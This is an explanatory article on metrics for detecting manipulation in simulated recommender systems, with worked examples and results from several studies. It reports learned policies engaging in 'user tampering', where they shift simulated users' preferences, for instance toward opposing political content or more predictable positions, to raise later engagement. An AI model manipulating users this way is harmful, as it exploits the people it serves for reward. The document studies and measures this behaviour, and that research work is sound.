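# Metrics for detecting manipulation in recommender-system simulations

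## What a recommender simulation contains and what counts as manipulation in it

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, articles, posts or products each user sees. Most such systems learn from how people respond, chiefly from clicks and time spent. What people see also changes what they like and believe, and so what they click on later. A system trained to collect clicks can therefore end up changing its users into people who click more. Researchers call some of this manipulation, but they disagree about how much of it counts.

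It is difficult to show that a deployed recommender manipulates people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that nearly all popular platforms keep their systems proprietary, and that a company has little to gain from a public demonstration that its product manipulates people. Much of the research therefore takes place in simulation. Researchers write artificial users, train a recommender on them, and compute a metric meant to detect whether the recommender has manipulated them. The metrics and the cases they get wrong differ a good deal, but the simulations are much alike.

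### One round of the loop

A simulation alternates between a recommender policy and a user model. The policy chooses what to show based on what it has already shown and what the user clicked. The user model contains a choice model, which turns the user's current preferences into probabilities of clicking, and preference dynamics, which change those preferences after the user sees or chooses something. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes this process as a recursion in which the policy turns a history into a slate (the list of items on the screen), the user chooses from the slate, and the choice is added to the history for the next round.

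Take a user with three interests, scored 1 for cooking, 0.5 for travel and 0 for politics. The policy opens with a slate of two items, one on cooking and one on travel. The user may click either or neither, and clicking nothing has a score of 0. Most simulators convert scores into clicks with the logit choice rule, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes as probably the most common model of user choice:

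P(user chooses x from slate s) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(y)), summing over every option y in s

Here u(x) is the user's score for item x, and β sets how strictly choices follow scores. The user picks at random when β = 0 and always takes the top-scoring option when β is very high. With β = 1 the three terms are exp(1) = 2.718, exp(0.5) = 1.649 and exp(0) = 1, so the user clicks cooking with probability 0.507, travel with probability 0.307, and nothing with probability 0.186. The program draws a random number to select the outcome, in this example cooking. The policy receives a reward of 1, as it would for any click. This reward is engagement, the observable response that the recommender is trained to maximise.

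The user's preferences then update. In this example, each politics item on a slate raises the user's interest in politics by 1, whether or not the user clicks it, and other items have no effect. Published simulators use richer rules. In *RecSim NG* (2021), a Google toolkit, the user's interests move towards or away from a consumed item depending on its quality, which the user discovers only after choosing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, users drift towards preferences that would make them engage more with the feed they expect to see. Some models also let users leave a recommender. In *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025), users pick a recommender before they pick an item, and they occasionally switch to another.

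### What a long horizon adds

Suppose the policy must choose between two slates, cooking with travel and cooking with politics. A myopic policy, one whose training counts only the immediate response, compares the chances of a click in the current round. The chance is 0.814 for the first slate and 0.788 for the second, so it shows cooking and travel. The user doesn't change, and the policy faces the same comparison next time.

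Reinforcement learning over a long horizon trains the policy, by trial and reward, to maximise a sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 the later terms vanish and the policy is myopic again. With γ near 1 the policy gains from anything it does now that makes the user easier to please later. Over three rounds of the example, the expected clicks come out like this:

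| Round | Cooking and travel | Cooking and politics | Interest in politics at the start of the round, second slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.814 | 0.845 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.910 | 2 |
| Sum | 2.441 | 2.543 | |

A long-horizon policy shows politics throughout, despite the slightly worse first round. Training favors this policy because it gains an extra tenth of a click, even though nobody set making the user political as a goal.

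Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, obtained a more elaborate version of this behaviour. Their recommender shows one article per round for 30 rounds, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing articles 40 per cent of the time and on each of the other kinds 10 per cent of the time. Seeing the opposing side's articles makes simulated users click more on their own side's. The learned policy uses roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly shows the left-wing user right-wing articles, which bring little reward at that point. Afterwards it gets more reward from left-wing articles because the user has become more likely to click on them. The policy did this for every simulated user except the centrist, with the sides reversed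 for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering, which means that a learned policy uses its effect on users' preferences to increase its later reward.

Training a recommender to plan ahead can raise engagement considerably. In the 2022 experiments of Carroll and colleagues, a policy trained with γ = 0.99 collected an average engagement of 7.49 per simulated user, against 5.71 for one trained by the same code with γ = 0. Two things limit what this comparison proves. The experimenters chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and they say real settings may lack that property. Also, the myopic policy (γ = 0) pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so some of the effect remains even without planning.

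### Why researchers simulate

The main advantage of a simulation is that it stores users' preferences as numbers, which an analyst can read directly. A log of real interactions contains slates and clicks, and the analyst has to infer the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason for using a simulated environment, because their metrics refer to users' internal preferences and real interactions never supply the true values to check an estimate against. They add that a fixed dataset doesn't help test a new policy, since the users in it were responding to an old one.

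The experimenter can also reset a simulated user to round one, keep the same random draws, and run a different policy. This gives the same user's history under two recommenders, which is impossible with a real person. A randomised trial on real people comes closest, but it measures average differences between groups. A simulation also harms no one if a policy drives its users to an extreme, which matters when the experiment trains a policy to see whether it will.

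The drawback is that the experimenter also wrote the preference dynamics. The example shows a gain from politics because it lets interest in politics grow without limit. Such a finding applies to people only as far as the user model resembles them.

### When influence counts as manipulation

After three rounds under the long-horizon policy, the user who began with no interest in politics ranks it above cooking and travel. Most readers will feel some unease at this. If the topic were astronomy instead, every number would be the same, but most of the unease would disappear. Something besides the size of the shift must therefore distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence, and philosophers have proposed several candidates for what it is.

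Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They contrast this with persuasion, which openly offers reasons a person can weigh, and with coercion, which openly removes every acceptable option but one. Carroll and colleagues (2023) write about AI systems whose designers may not have intended any manipulation, and they sort the possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Adding the idea that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, which is prominent in the philosophical literature, gives five criteria, and a simulation handles some of them much better than others.

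**Incentive.** A recommender has an incentive to change its users if doing so raises its reward in training. This is the easiest criterion to check in a simulation, because the experimenter knows both the reward and the preference dynamics. In the example, the incentive is worth 0.10 clicks over three rounds. Researchers often establish an incentive with a causal diagram that traces a path from the recommender's action through the user's preferences to the reward. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation. A badly trained system may never act on it, and Carroll and colleagues observe that a randomly initialised system could, though this is very unlikely, be arbitrarily manipulative without one. Useful systems can also have the incentive. A tutoring program that learns which order of mathematics exercises works best is supposed to change what its students believe.

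**Intent.** This criterion is meant to separate accidental effects from systematic ones. Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The definition leaves open what "understand as planning" requires, and some formal proposals need access to the system's own model of the world, which many learned policies do not represent in any readable form. In a simulation, one can instead test behaviour by switching off the preference dynamics, retraining, and checking whether the policy changes. In the example it would change, because with interest in politics fixed at 0, cooking and travel is the better slate in every round. The original policy therefore shows politics only because doing so changes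 the user's interests.

Philosophers dispute whether that is enough for *manipulation*, and no experiment settles the question. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses almost exactly this case, an algorithm that tries out content and keeps whatever raises engagement. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate. One can also call the influence "manipulation-like", or locate the fault in the system's or its designer's lack of concern for how the influence works. Researchers who call a simulated policy manipulative take a position in this dispute, usually without saying so.

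**Covertness.** The user in the example consists of three numbers and a choice rule, so it cannot be aware or unaware of influence, and the experimenter has to stipulate that the influence is hidden. This is fairly plausible for real recommenders, since few people know how their feed works, though Carroll and colleagues ask whether the ignorance that counts is of the decision procedure, of the training, or of the fact that a system is operating at all. Covertness is also disputed as a criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires, which seems about right.

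**Bypassing reason.** A simulation can show influence bypassing a user's reasoning only if the user model includes some reasoning. The plain logit rule has none, so it treats an argument and a trick identically if they raise a score by the same amount. A user model can represent the difference better if it includes a belief and a way for that belief to go wrong. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues (2022) form expectations about future slates from the latest one, but they exaggerate its mix of content. The model cubes each kind's share and rescales the results, so a slate split 60/40 between two kinds leads the user to expect a split of about 77/23. This imitates availability bias, the human tendency to overrate what comes easily to mind. One could measure the gap between what such a user expects and what the catalogue holds. A policy that gains reward by widening that gap looks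 much more like the exploitation that Susser and colleagues describe, although the weakness it exploits was written into the model by the experimenters.

**Harm.** One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss says that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off overall without it. A simulation can rerun the user without the action, but applying the definition also requires a measure of welfare, meaning how good the outcome is for the user by a standard other than engagement. The logit rule does not supply one, as the example of politics and astronomy shows. Someone has to write the welfare function, and Carroll and colleagues expect any such line between harmful and harmless shifts to be politically fraught outside simple settings. It is also doubtful that manipulation requires harm, since a paternalistic nudge may benefit its target and still wrong them. *Autonomy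 and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

A simulation can therefore measure how far preferences moved, whether moving them increased the recommender's reward, and whether the policy would have acted differently if preferences could not move. Most metrics measure only the first. Research on chatbots with live participants similarly measures change in place of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, but uses the change in the user's beliefs to evaluate whether a tool that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. This substitution is reasonable as long as one remembers that a change in beliefs doesn't show whether the steering was covert or had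 a hidden objective.

### The four choices inside every metric

To decide whether a simulation shows manipulation, a researcher has to choose what to measure, which baseline to compare it with, how to calculate the distance between them, and how large that distance must be to count as manipulation. Papers tend to argue for one or two of these choices and make the rest with little discussion.

Metrics usually measure the user's preferences, but they can also measure clicks, welfare, the spread of opinion in a population, or the policy itself, as in the retraining test for intent. Clicks have the advantage that real platforms record them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) considered basing metrics on behaviour alone, without assuming a choice model, but noted that this would lose the underlying structure of preferences.

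The baseline is what the researcher compares the outcome with. Under the long-horizon policy, the example's user finishes three rounds with an interest in politics of 3, which is a shift of 3 from the user's starting point. A recommender that picked one of the two slates by coin toss each round would leave the user at 1.5 on average, so the shift relative to that baseline is 1.5. Carroll and colleagues use both kinds of comparison. They treat the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender and call the changes it produces natural preference shifts.

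How far the user has moved depends on how we measure distance. In units of preference, the user has moved by 3. We could also measure the change in behaviour, here the probability of clicking politics on a slate of cooking and politics, which has risen from 0.21 to 0.84, a difference of 0.63. If the same policy runs for three more rounds, the first distance doubles to 6, but the second rises only to 0.78, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A researcher using the first measure would report that the user kept changing steadily, while one using the second would report that most of the change was over by round three.

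The threshold gets the least attention. At one extreme, "any significant change in preference" counts as manipulation, a definition that Carroll and colleagues (2023) quote from earlier work and reject. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers treat shifts that differ markedly from ones they trust as a reason to investigate further, and in practice they compare policies with one another. This avoids naming a cut-off but can only show which policy is worse. With a cut-off of 2 units of preference, the user in the example has been manipulated if the baseline is the starting point, but not if it is the coin toss.

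## Distance between preferences before and after

The simplest way to look for manipulation is to measure the distance between a user's preferences at the start and end of a simulation. Because the baseline is the user's own starting preferences, the analyst needs only one run and no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. However, a change that is large under one common distance measure can be small under another.

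### Three distances on one user

The user from the earlier example starts with scores of 1 for cooking, 0.5 for travel and 0 for politics. If we treat the scores before and after as two vectors, we can measure the Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it depends only on the proportions among the interests. A rank-based distance uses only the order of the interests. The simplest version, which underlies Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of interests that have swapped order.

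| What happens to the user | Final scores (cooking, travel, politics) | Euclidean | Cosine | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of politics | 1, 0.5, 3 | 3.00 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| Six rounds of politics | 1, 0.5, 6 | 6.00 | 0.82 | 2 of 3 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 1.73 | 0.09 | 0 of 3 |
| Every score doubles | 2, 1, 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Travel overtakes cooking | 1, 1.1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1 of 3 |

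For the user whose every score rises by 1, the probability of clicking something on a slate of cooking and travel rises from 0.81 to 0.92. The user has become keener on whatever the feed contains, and a recommender rewarded for clicks gains from that as much as from any change of topic. Yet the cosine distance is small and the ranking hasn't changed, so either measure would give a false negative for a policy that made its users compulsive.

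The opposite problem occurs when travel overtakes cooking. A rise of 0.6 in one score reverses the order of a third of the pairs, but a rise of 0.01 would have done the same if the two interests had started nearly level. Euclidean distance avoids both problems, but its scale depends on the simulator. A distance of 3 means something different when scores run from 0 to 1 in each of a hundred topics than when they can grow without limit, so Euclidean distances from different simulators are not comparable.

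Researchers who work with logs have no true scores, so they apply these distances to vectors learned by a model. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) measures the Euclidean distance between a user's learned vectors in successive periods. It compares this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the categories of items the user interacted with in those periods. The two measures correlate strongly, which is some evidence that the learned vectors follow behaviour, but neither shows why the user changed.

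### Mirror's stages and assumptions

Mirror is a simulation framework that uses the before-and-after comparison as a benchmark for manipulation. Zhu, Qin and colleagues built it in *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) to test whether recommenders get more clicks by modelling users' preferences more accurately or by exploiting users' biases. Each evaluation has four stages.

1. Each simulated user sees every item in the catalogue alone, as a slate of one, before any recommender has run. The probability of a click on that item becomes the user's initial preference for it.
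2. Ready-made policies interact with the users to produce training data. One policy ranks items by initial preference and another pursues clicks, and the experimenters mix their data in different proportions.
3. The experimenters train recommenders on these mixtures and run them on the same users.
4. They compute the metrics from the interactions and the initial preferences.

Zhu and colleagues study two kinds of influence, the arrangement of items within a slate and the sequence of slates over time. Showing items alone at round zero avoids both. However, "initial" refers only to the start of the simulation. In one experiment, users begin with a history of clicks from a live platform, so their initial preferences already reflect whatever influence that platform's recommender had on them.

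The framework assumes that a user's behaviour truly reflects their preferences at that moment, so an impulsive click counts as a preference. It also assumes that a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences change during the interaction and the change increases the platform's revenue, for instance through clicks or purchases. Zhu and colleagues leave intent out of this definition because they consider it hard to establish in a black-box system and argue, from a consequentialist standpoint, that the harm to users is the same with or without intent.

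This makes manipulation measurable, but the definition is very broad. Under it, a music service that introduces a listener to jazz and gets more plays as a result has manipulated the listener, even if the service announced its plan and the listener is delighted. The definition drops several criteria from the previous section, namely intent, covertness, bypassed reasoning and a separate test of harm, and keeps something close to incentive. Read literally, it also doesn't require the recommender to cause the change. A user who takes up football during a World Cup and then clicks on more football satisfies both conditions.

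### Preference Shift

Mirror's metric for change over several rounds is Preference Shift. It takes the K items the user would be most likely to click if each appeared alone, sorts them, and compares this list at round r with the list at round zero:

PS = 1 − RBO(L₀, Lᵣ), where RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A(d), summing over depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of the agreement between two lists at each depth. The agreement at depth d, A(d), is the number of items that the lists' top d places share, divided by d. The weights add up to 1, and the parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they fall with depth. Preference Shift is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common.

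*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring RBO to Kendall's tau, which requires both lists to contain the same items and gives a swap at the bottom as much weight as a swap at the top. Both reasons apply to Mirror, since a user's favourites at the end may include items that were far from making the list at the start.

Suppose politics moves from third place to first, pushing cooking and travel down a place each, and the rest of the ranking is unchanged. At depth 1 the lists share nothing, so the agreement is 0. At depth 2 they share cooking, so it is 0.5. From depth 3 onwards it is 1. With p = 0.9, the first two weights are 0.1 and 0.09, which gives a shift of 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.145. With p = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the same change gives 0.625. A reported Preference Shift is therefore hard to interpret without the value of p.

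The formula sums over infinitely many depths, but real lists are finite. If the sum stops at depth k, the weights add up to only 1 − p^k, and two identical lists get a shift of p^k instead of 0. At k = 10 and p = 0.9, that shift is 0.35. The politics example, computed the same way, gives 0.49, most of which comes from the missing tail. As *Don't Measure Once* (2026) notes, a truncated RBO is a lower bound on the true value, because any overlap further down could only add to it. The corresponding shift is therefore an upper bound.

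*Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) recommends summing until the weights are close to zero. For short lists, one can instead divide the truncated RBO by 1 − p^k, or assume that agreement stays the same beyond the last depth. Both corrections give identical lists a shift of 0, but they can differ for other lists. In the politics example, the first gives 0.22 and the second gives the original 0.145.

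Zhu and colleagues give the infinite sum but apply it to lists of K items. They do not report p or K for their experiments, or describe any correction. An uncorrected sum cannot give a shift below p^K, so their results allow a partial check.

### What the sequential experiments found

Mirror's sequential experiments cover a synthetic world and a user model fitted to game data. (Slates have a separate metric, the Manipulation Score, which a later section covers.)

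The synthetic world has ten topics with ten documents each. Every user has an interest between 0 and 1 in each topic and a limited budget of time. In each of up to 20 rounds, the policy picks one document from ten random candidates. Documents have a hidden quality that varies by topic, and better ones use up less of the budget, so a user who sees them stays longer. The "Unbiased Oracle" always follows the user's initial interests. The "Planner Oracle" estimates how many clicks each topic would bring if it kept recommending that topic for the rest of the session. Zhu and colleagues also trained two neural networks on an equal mixture of the two oracles' data, one that uses the user's earlier clicks in the session and one that does not.

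The other experiment uses a user model from RL4RS, a benchmark built on logs from NetEase Games. The model is a neural network that predicts clicks from a user's past clicks, and each new click is added to the history. A user's preferences at any round are the network's predictions given the history so far. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks replaces the planner. The learned policies in this experiment were trained entirely on data from that click-trained policy. The table gives the main results, and its fourth column shows the share of clicks that went to the user's initial favourites.

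| Experiment | Policy | Click rate | Share on initial favourites | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Follows initial preferences | 0.3633 | 0.6692 | 0.0024 |
| Synthetic | Network without session memory | 0.3725 | 0.5283 | 0.0074 |
| Synthetic | Network with session memory | 0.3827 | 0.3195 | 0.0140 |
| Synthetic | Planner | 0.3860 | 0.2801 | 0.0203 |
| Game data | Follows initial preferences | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 |
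| Game data | Six learned recommenders | 0.4534–0.4947 | 0.6106–0.6967 | 0.7558–0.7687 |
| Game data | Trained for clicks | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 |

In the synthetic world, the planner shifts preferences about eight times as far as the policy that follows initial interests, but both shifts are tiny in absolute terms. Zhu and colleagues explain that preferences change only for the topics a user sees, so most of the ranking stays intact. The share of clicks on initial favourites moves much further, from 0.67 to 0.28, so anyone looking only at Preference Shift would underestimate how differently the planner's users behave. The planner also gets fewer clicks than the other policy in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth, which looks like user tampering that gives up early clicks to gain later ones.

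Truncation can't explain much here. The smallest shift is 0.0024, so p^K is at most 0.0024. With p = 0.9, that would require lists of at least 58 of the catalogue's 100 items. Ties could have been a problem, because all ten documents in a topic tie if a click depends only on the topic. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that RBO can change substantially depending on how ties are handled. Random tie-breaking would have shuffled the top ten even for a user who never changed. The small shifts suggest that the order within topics, however it arose, stayed the same from round to round.

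It is less clear that the planner did anything wrong. It gets its extra clicks by moving users towards topics with better documents. If "quality" has its usual meaning, the planner is helping users find better material. But the only stated effect of quality on the session is that users stay longer. If that is all it means, the planner is steering users towards whatever keeps them there, whether or not it benefits them. The numbers are the same under both readings, and Mirror's definition counts both as manipulation.

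### When the unbiased policy moves users most of the way

In the game experiment, the policy that follows initial preferences produces a shift of 0.6495, and the policy trained for clicks produces 0.7736. The supposedly unbiased policy's shift is thus 84 per cent as large as the other's, even though practically all its clicks are on items the user favoured at the start. This surprising result could have several explanations.

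The policy may change its users, in which case the shift is real and the name "unbiased" is misleading. The name describes how the policy orders items, not how those items affect users. Showing users their existing favourites fills their history with those favourites, and in the user model this may make them like similar items more or tire of them.

The user model may also be unstable. Adding any click to the history changes the network's prediction for every item. If many items have nearly equal click probabilities, tiny changes will reorder the top of the list, as with the near-tie between cooking and travel. Preference Shift would then be large under any policy, so it would be weak evidence about recommenders.

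Truncation is also still possible. Zhu and colleagues say they usually fix K for a given dataset, so the lists here may be shorter than in the synthetic world. With K = 5 and p = 0.9, an uncorrected sum would give a distance of 0.59 for a user whose preferences hadn't changed. There is no evidence that this happened, and computing the metric at round zero, where it must be 0, would quickly show whether it did.

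Whichever explanation is right, 0.7736 doesn't measure the amount of manipulation, because a baseline fixed at the start doesn't account for what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Zhu and colleagues partly concede this in practice by subtracting the unbiased policy's value when they plot how the shift varies with the training data, though they describe the subtraction as a matter of presentation. It leaves 0.124 for the click-trained policy.

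That remainder is more informative, but it ignores direction because each shift is only a distance from the starting point. Two policies could each move a user by 0.65 and leave the user with entirely different favourites, yet the remainder would be 0. Comparing the policies properly requires comparing the user's final preferences under each one.

The differences among the learned recommenders are smaller still. Zhu and colleagues tested three network designs, each in a static version, whose record of the user's clicks stops at the start of the session, and a dynamic version, whose record keeps growing during it. The dynamic version shifts preferences more in all three designs, by 0.007 to 0.013. That consistency is some evidence of a real difference, although the paper gives one figure per recommender and no measure of spread. When most of the training data comes from the unbiased policy,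 however, the static versions produce the larger shifts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the dynamic versions then overfit to recent clicks that had no bearing on what the policy showed. Training data seems to matter at least as much as design, and a recommender trained on a manipulative predecessor's logs tends to reproduce its behaviour.

### Drift towards labelled content

None of these distances distinguishes a user who drifted into politics from one who drifted into astronomy. In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) add a direction by labelling half of a catalogue's items "harmful" and half "neutral", then measuring movement towards the harmful ones.

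Their simulated users choose one item at every step. With probability γ (resistance), a user ignores the recommendations and picks from the whole catalogue, usually by personal taste but with a small probability η at random. Otherwise the user picks from the recommended list, following the recommender's scores with probability δ (inertia) and personal taste the rest of the time. The recommender, RecVAE, uses collaborative filtering, so it suggests what people with overlapping histories chose. The experimenters train it once and then feed it each user's growing history. After 100 steps they restore the original history and start again, 50 times in all.

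Algorithmic Drift Score, or ADS, summarises the paths a user takes through the catalogue. The calculation first counts how often the user went from each item to each other item, and converts the counts into probabilities. This gives a network of items on which one can simulate a random walk. Write Pr(h|n) for the probability that a walk starting from a neutral item ends on a harmful one, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

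ADS = Pr(h|h) · Pr(h|n) − Pr(n|n) · Pr(n|h)

If a walk ends on harmful content with probability 0.9 when it starts there and 0.3 when it starts on neutral content, the score is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.20. Since every walk ends on either harmful or neutral content, the products cancel and the formula reduces to Pr(h|h) + Pr(h|n) − 1, in this case 0.9 + 0.3 − 1. The score ranges from −1, where every walk ends on neutral content, to 1, where every walk ends on harmful content.

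Despite its name, the score measures a user's current position, not how far the user has moved. Someone who consumed only harmful content before the simulation, and continues to, scores close to 1 without having drifted. Under the formula, a score of 0 means unaltered preferences only for users who started in the middle, although Coppolillo and colleagues state this without that restriction. Comparing the score with the same user's score without a recommender does show drift, and their experiments include this comparison.

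The other metric, Delta Target Consumption (DTC), is a true before-and-after difference:

DTC = harmful share of (past items + simulated items) − harmful share of past items

A user with 20 past items, 2 of them harmful, starts with a harmful share of 10 per cent. If the simulation adds 80 new items and 24 are harmful, the combined share is 26 per cent and DTC is 16 percentage points. The new items alone are 30 per cent harmful, but the combined share includes the old items, so DTC shows less drift for users with longer histories, even when their new behaviour is the same.

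Coppolillo and colleagues tested both metrics on 2,000 synthetic users. Harmful items made up at most 20 per cent of non-radicalized users' histories, at least 80 per cent of radicalized users' histories, and a share in between for semi-radicalized users. The first test varied the number of semi-radicalized users, with γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. When 90 per cent of users were semi-radicalized and 5 per cent were at each extreme, both metrics showed marked drift. When the three groups were equal in size, the drift almost vanished and the results matched those without a recommender. This pattern is expected of collaborative filtering, because semi-radicalized users share items with both extremes and so link the two groups for the algorithm.

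A further test varied resistance (0, 0.05 and 0.1) and inertia (0.5, 0.75 and 1). Drift was strongest at resistance 0 and inertia 1, where users never left the recommended list and always followed the recommender's scores. It was weakest at the highest resistance and lowest inertia. In both tests, the metrics rose when the experimenters gave the recommender more power over choices. This is a sensible check of sensitivity, but a metric could pass it and still flag harmless influence.

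The last test raised η, the random share, from 0.01 to 0.1. ADS barely changed, while DTC shifted slightly towards whichever category a user had consumed less. Coppolillo and colleagues take this as evidence that ADS is robust to noise, but the test added little noise. Users pick at random only when they ignore the list, and γ was 0.1, so even at the highest setting only about one choice in a hundred was random. DTC probably shifted because it counts distinct items, which gives a stray pick in one of the 50 runs the same weight as an item the user chose in all of them.

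A more basic difficulty is that these users' preferences are fixed numbers, and only their consumption changes. A non-radicalized user who ends up on harmful content has followed a recommendation list that contained it and would go back to neutral content if the recommender disappeared. That could still be worth preventing, but it isn't a preference shift in the sense Mirror measures. It also wouldn't meet the other part of Mirror's definition of manipulation, since every user picks exactly one item per step and the recommender collects 100 choices per run however far anyone's consumption drifts.

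## Comparison with how preferences would have changed anyway

A metric that compares users' current tastes with their initial ones attributes every change to the recommender, including changes that come from new friends or boredom with an old hobby. It also misses cases where a recommender stops people's tastes from changing.

In the cooking, travel and politics example, choosing between the two slates by coin toss would have produced a shift of 1.5, half of the long-horizon policy's shift of 3. The myopic policy always shows cooking and travel, so interest in politics stays at 0 and the before-and-after distance is 0. Compared with the coin toss, however, both policies differ by 1.5, in opposite directions.

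A counterfactual baseline handles both cases. It compares a user's preferences in each round with those the user would have had in that round under another recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in the most detail.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues measure how far the preferences of a policy's users depart from "safe shifts", which are some ways preferences could develop that a designer would be fairly comfortable with. They don't try to define a manipulative shift. Since nobody can list every harmless way preferences might change, the method will flag some harmless policies, which they accept in order to be cautious.

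"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposes two safe shifts as baselines. One is no shift at all, which keeps the user's initial preferences as the baseline throughout and which the paper describes as very crude. The other is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how someone changes when they have access to all content, can take all of it in, and decide for themselves what to become. No such person exists to collect data from, so the experiments substitute a user who sees random slates. Random slates at least aren't chosen to serve any aim, and they don't skew the user's idea of what is available.

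The distance between a policy's users and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ], summing over the steps t of the session

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t under the tested policy, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and uₜ(safe) is what those preferences would have been on the safe path. An item's score is its dot product with the user's preferences. D scores each chosen item under both sets of preferences and adds up the differences. It is large when people choose items they like but would not have liked without the policy.

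In the experiments, items and preferences are vectors of length 1 in a plane, so each is a point on a circle and an angle describes it. The score is the cosine of the angle between item and preference, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° under the random recommender. For a single step, the formula gives:

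| Preference now | Item chosen | Score now | Score at 130° (initial) | Score at 80° (natural) | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 130° | 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 270° | 200° | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.84 |

A policy that has moved the user to 270° scores badly against both baselines. A policy that has kept the user at 130° scores perfectly against the initial preferences, and only comparison with the natural baseline shows that the user's preferences would otherwise have changed.

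The item at 200° is a less reassuring case, because the distance from the initial baseline is 0 even though the user has moved 140° from the starting point. The item lies exactly halfway between the old preference and the new one, so the two scores cancel. D depends on what the policy shows as well as on where the user has ended up, so a policy could move people a long way without raising D by showing them items midway between their old and new preferences. D does have the advantage of ignoring changes in item rankings that don't affect how much a user likes what they chose, whereas a rank-based distance can exaggerate them.

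### Users who become easier to predict at 270°

The experimenters start all simulated users near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and spread the content evenly around the circle in 36 bins. A slate is a mixture of bins. Users must choose something from each slate, and they choose by the logit rule, with each bin's probability scaled by its share of the slate.

The recommender's incentive to shift users comes from β, the number that sets how strictly choices follow scores. β varies with the user's position and has local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Given an even mixture of all content, a user's choices score 0.45 on average at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. The scores differ because users at 270° choose less randomly, not because the content there is better or more plentiful. A recommender rewarded for engagement therefore earns almost twice as much reward from a user at 270° as from one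 at 80°.

The users drift towards preferences that promise more engagement with the feed they expect, judging with a weight of 0.9 on their present preferences and 0.1 on the new ones. Under the random recommender, the group stays fairly spread out and drifts towards 80°. A policy trained by reinforcement learning gathers the users around 270°, and the myopic policy pushes them the same way, but less strongly.

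Whether that is bad depends on what the angles represent. Carroll and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a political axis, and they note that higher engagement at 270° doesn't make it a better position to hold. The simulator also includes nothing that would make it a worse one.

### The results with full knowledge of the users

For the main comparison, the experimenters computed the scores using the simulator's true preference dynamics, which they call oracle evaluation. They also trained penalized versions of both policies, with a reward that weights all three scores equally instead of counting engagement alone. The figures are session totals averaged over 1,000 sessions, and subtracting them gives the two distances.

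| | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalized myopic | Penalized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (score under present preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same choices, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Distance from initial | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| Distance from natural | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

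Users under the reinforcement-learning policy are very engaged with content that would not have interested them at the start, and that they would have disliked overall if their preferences had developed naturally. Their preferences end up farther from the natural baseline than from where they started because the policy and natural drift shift them in opposite directions.

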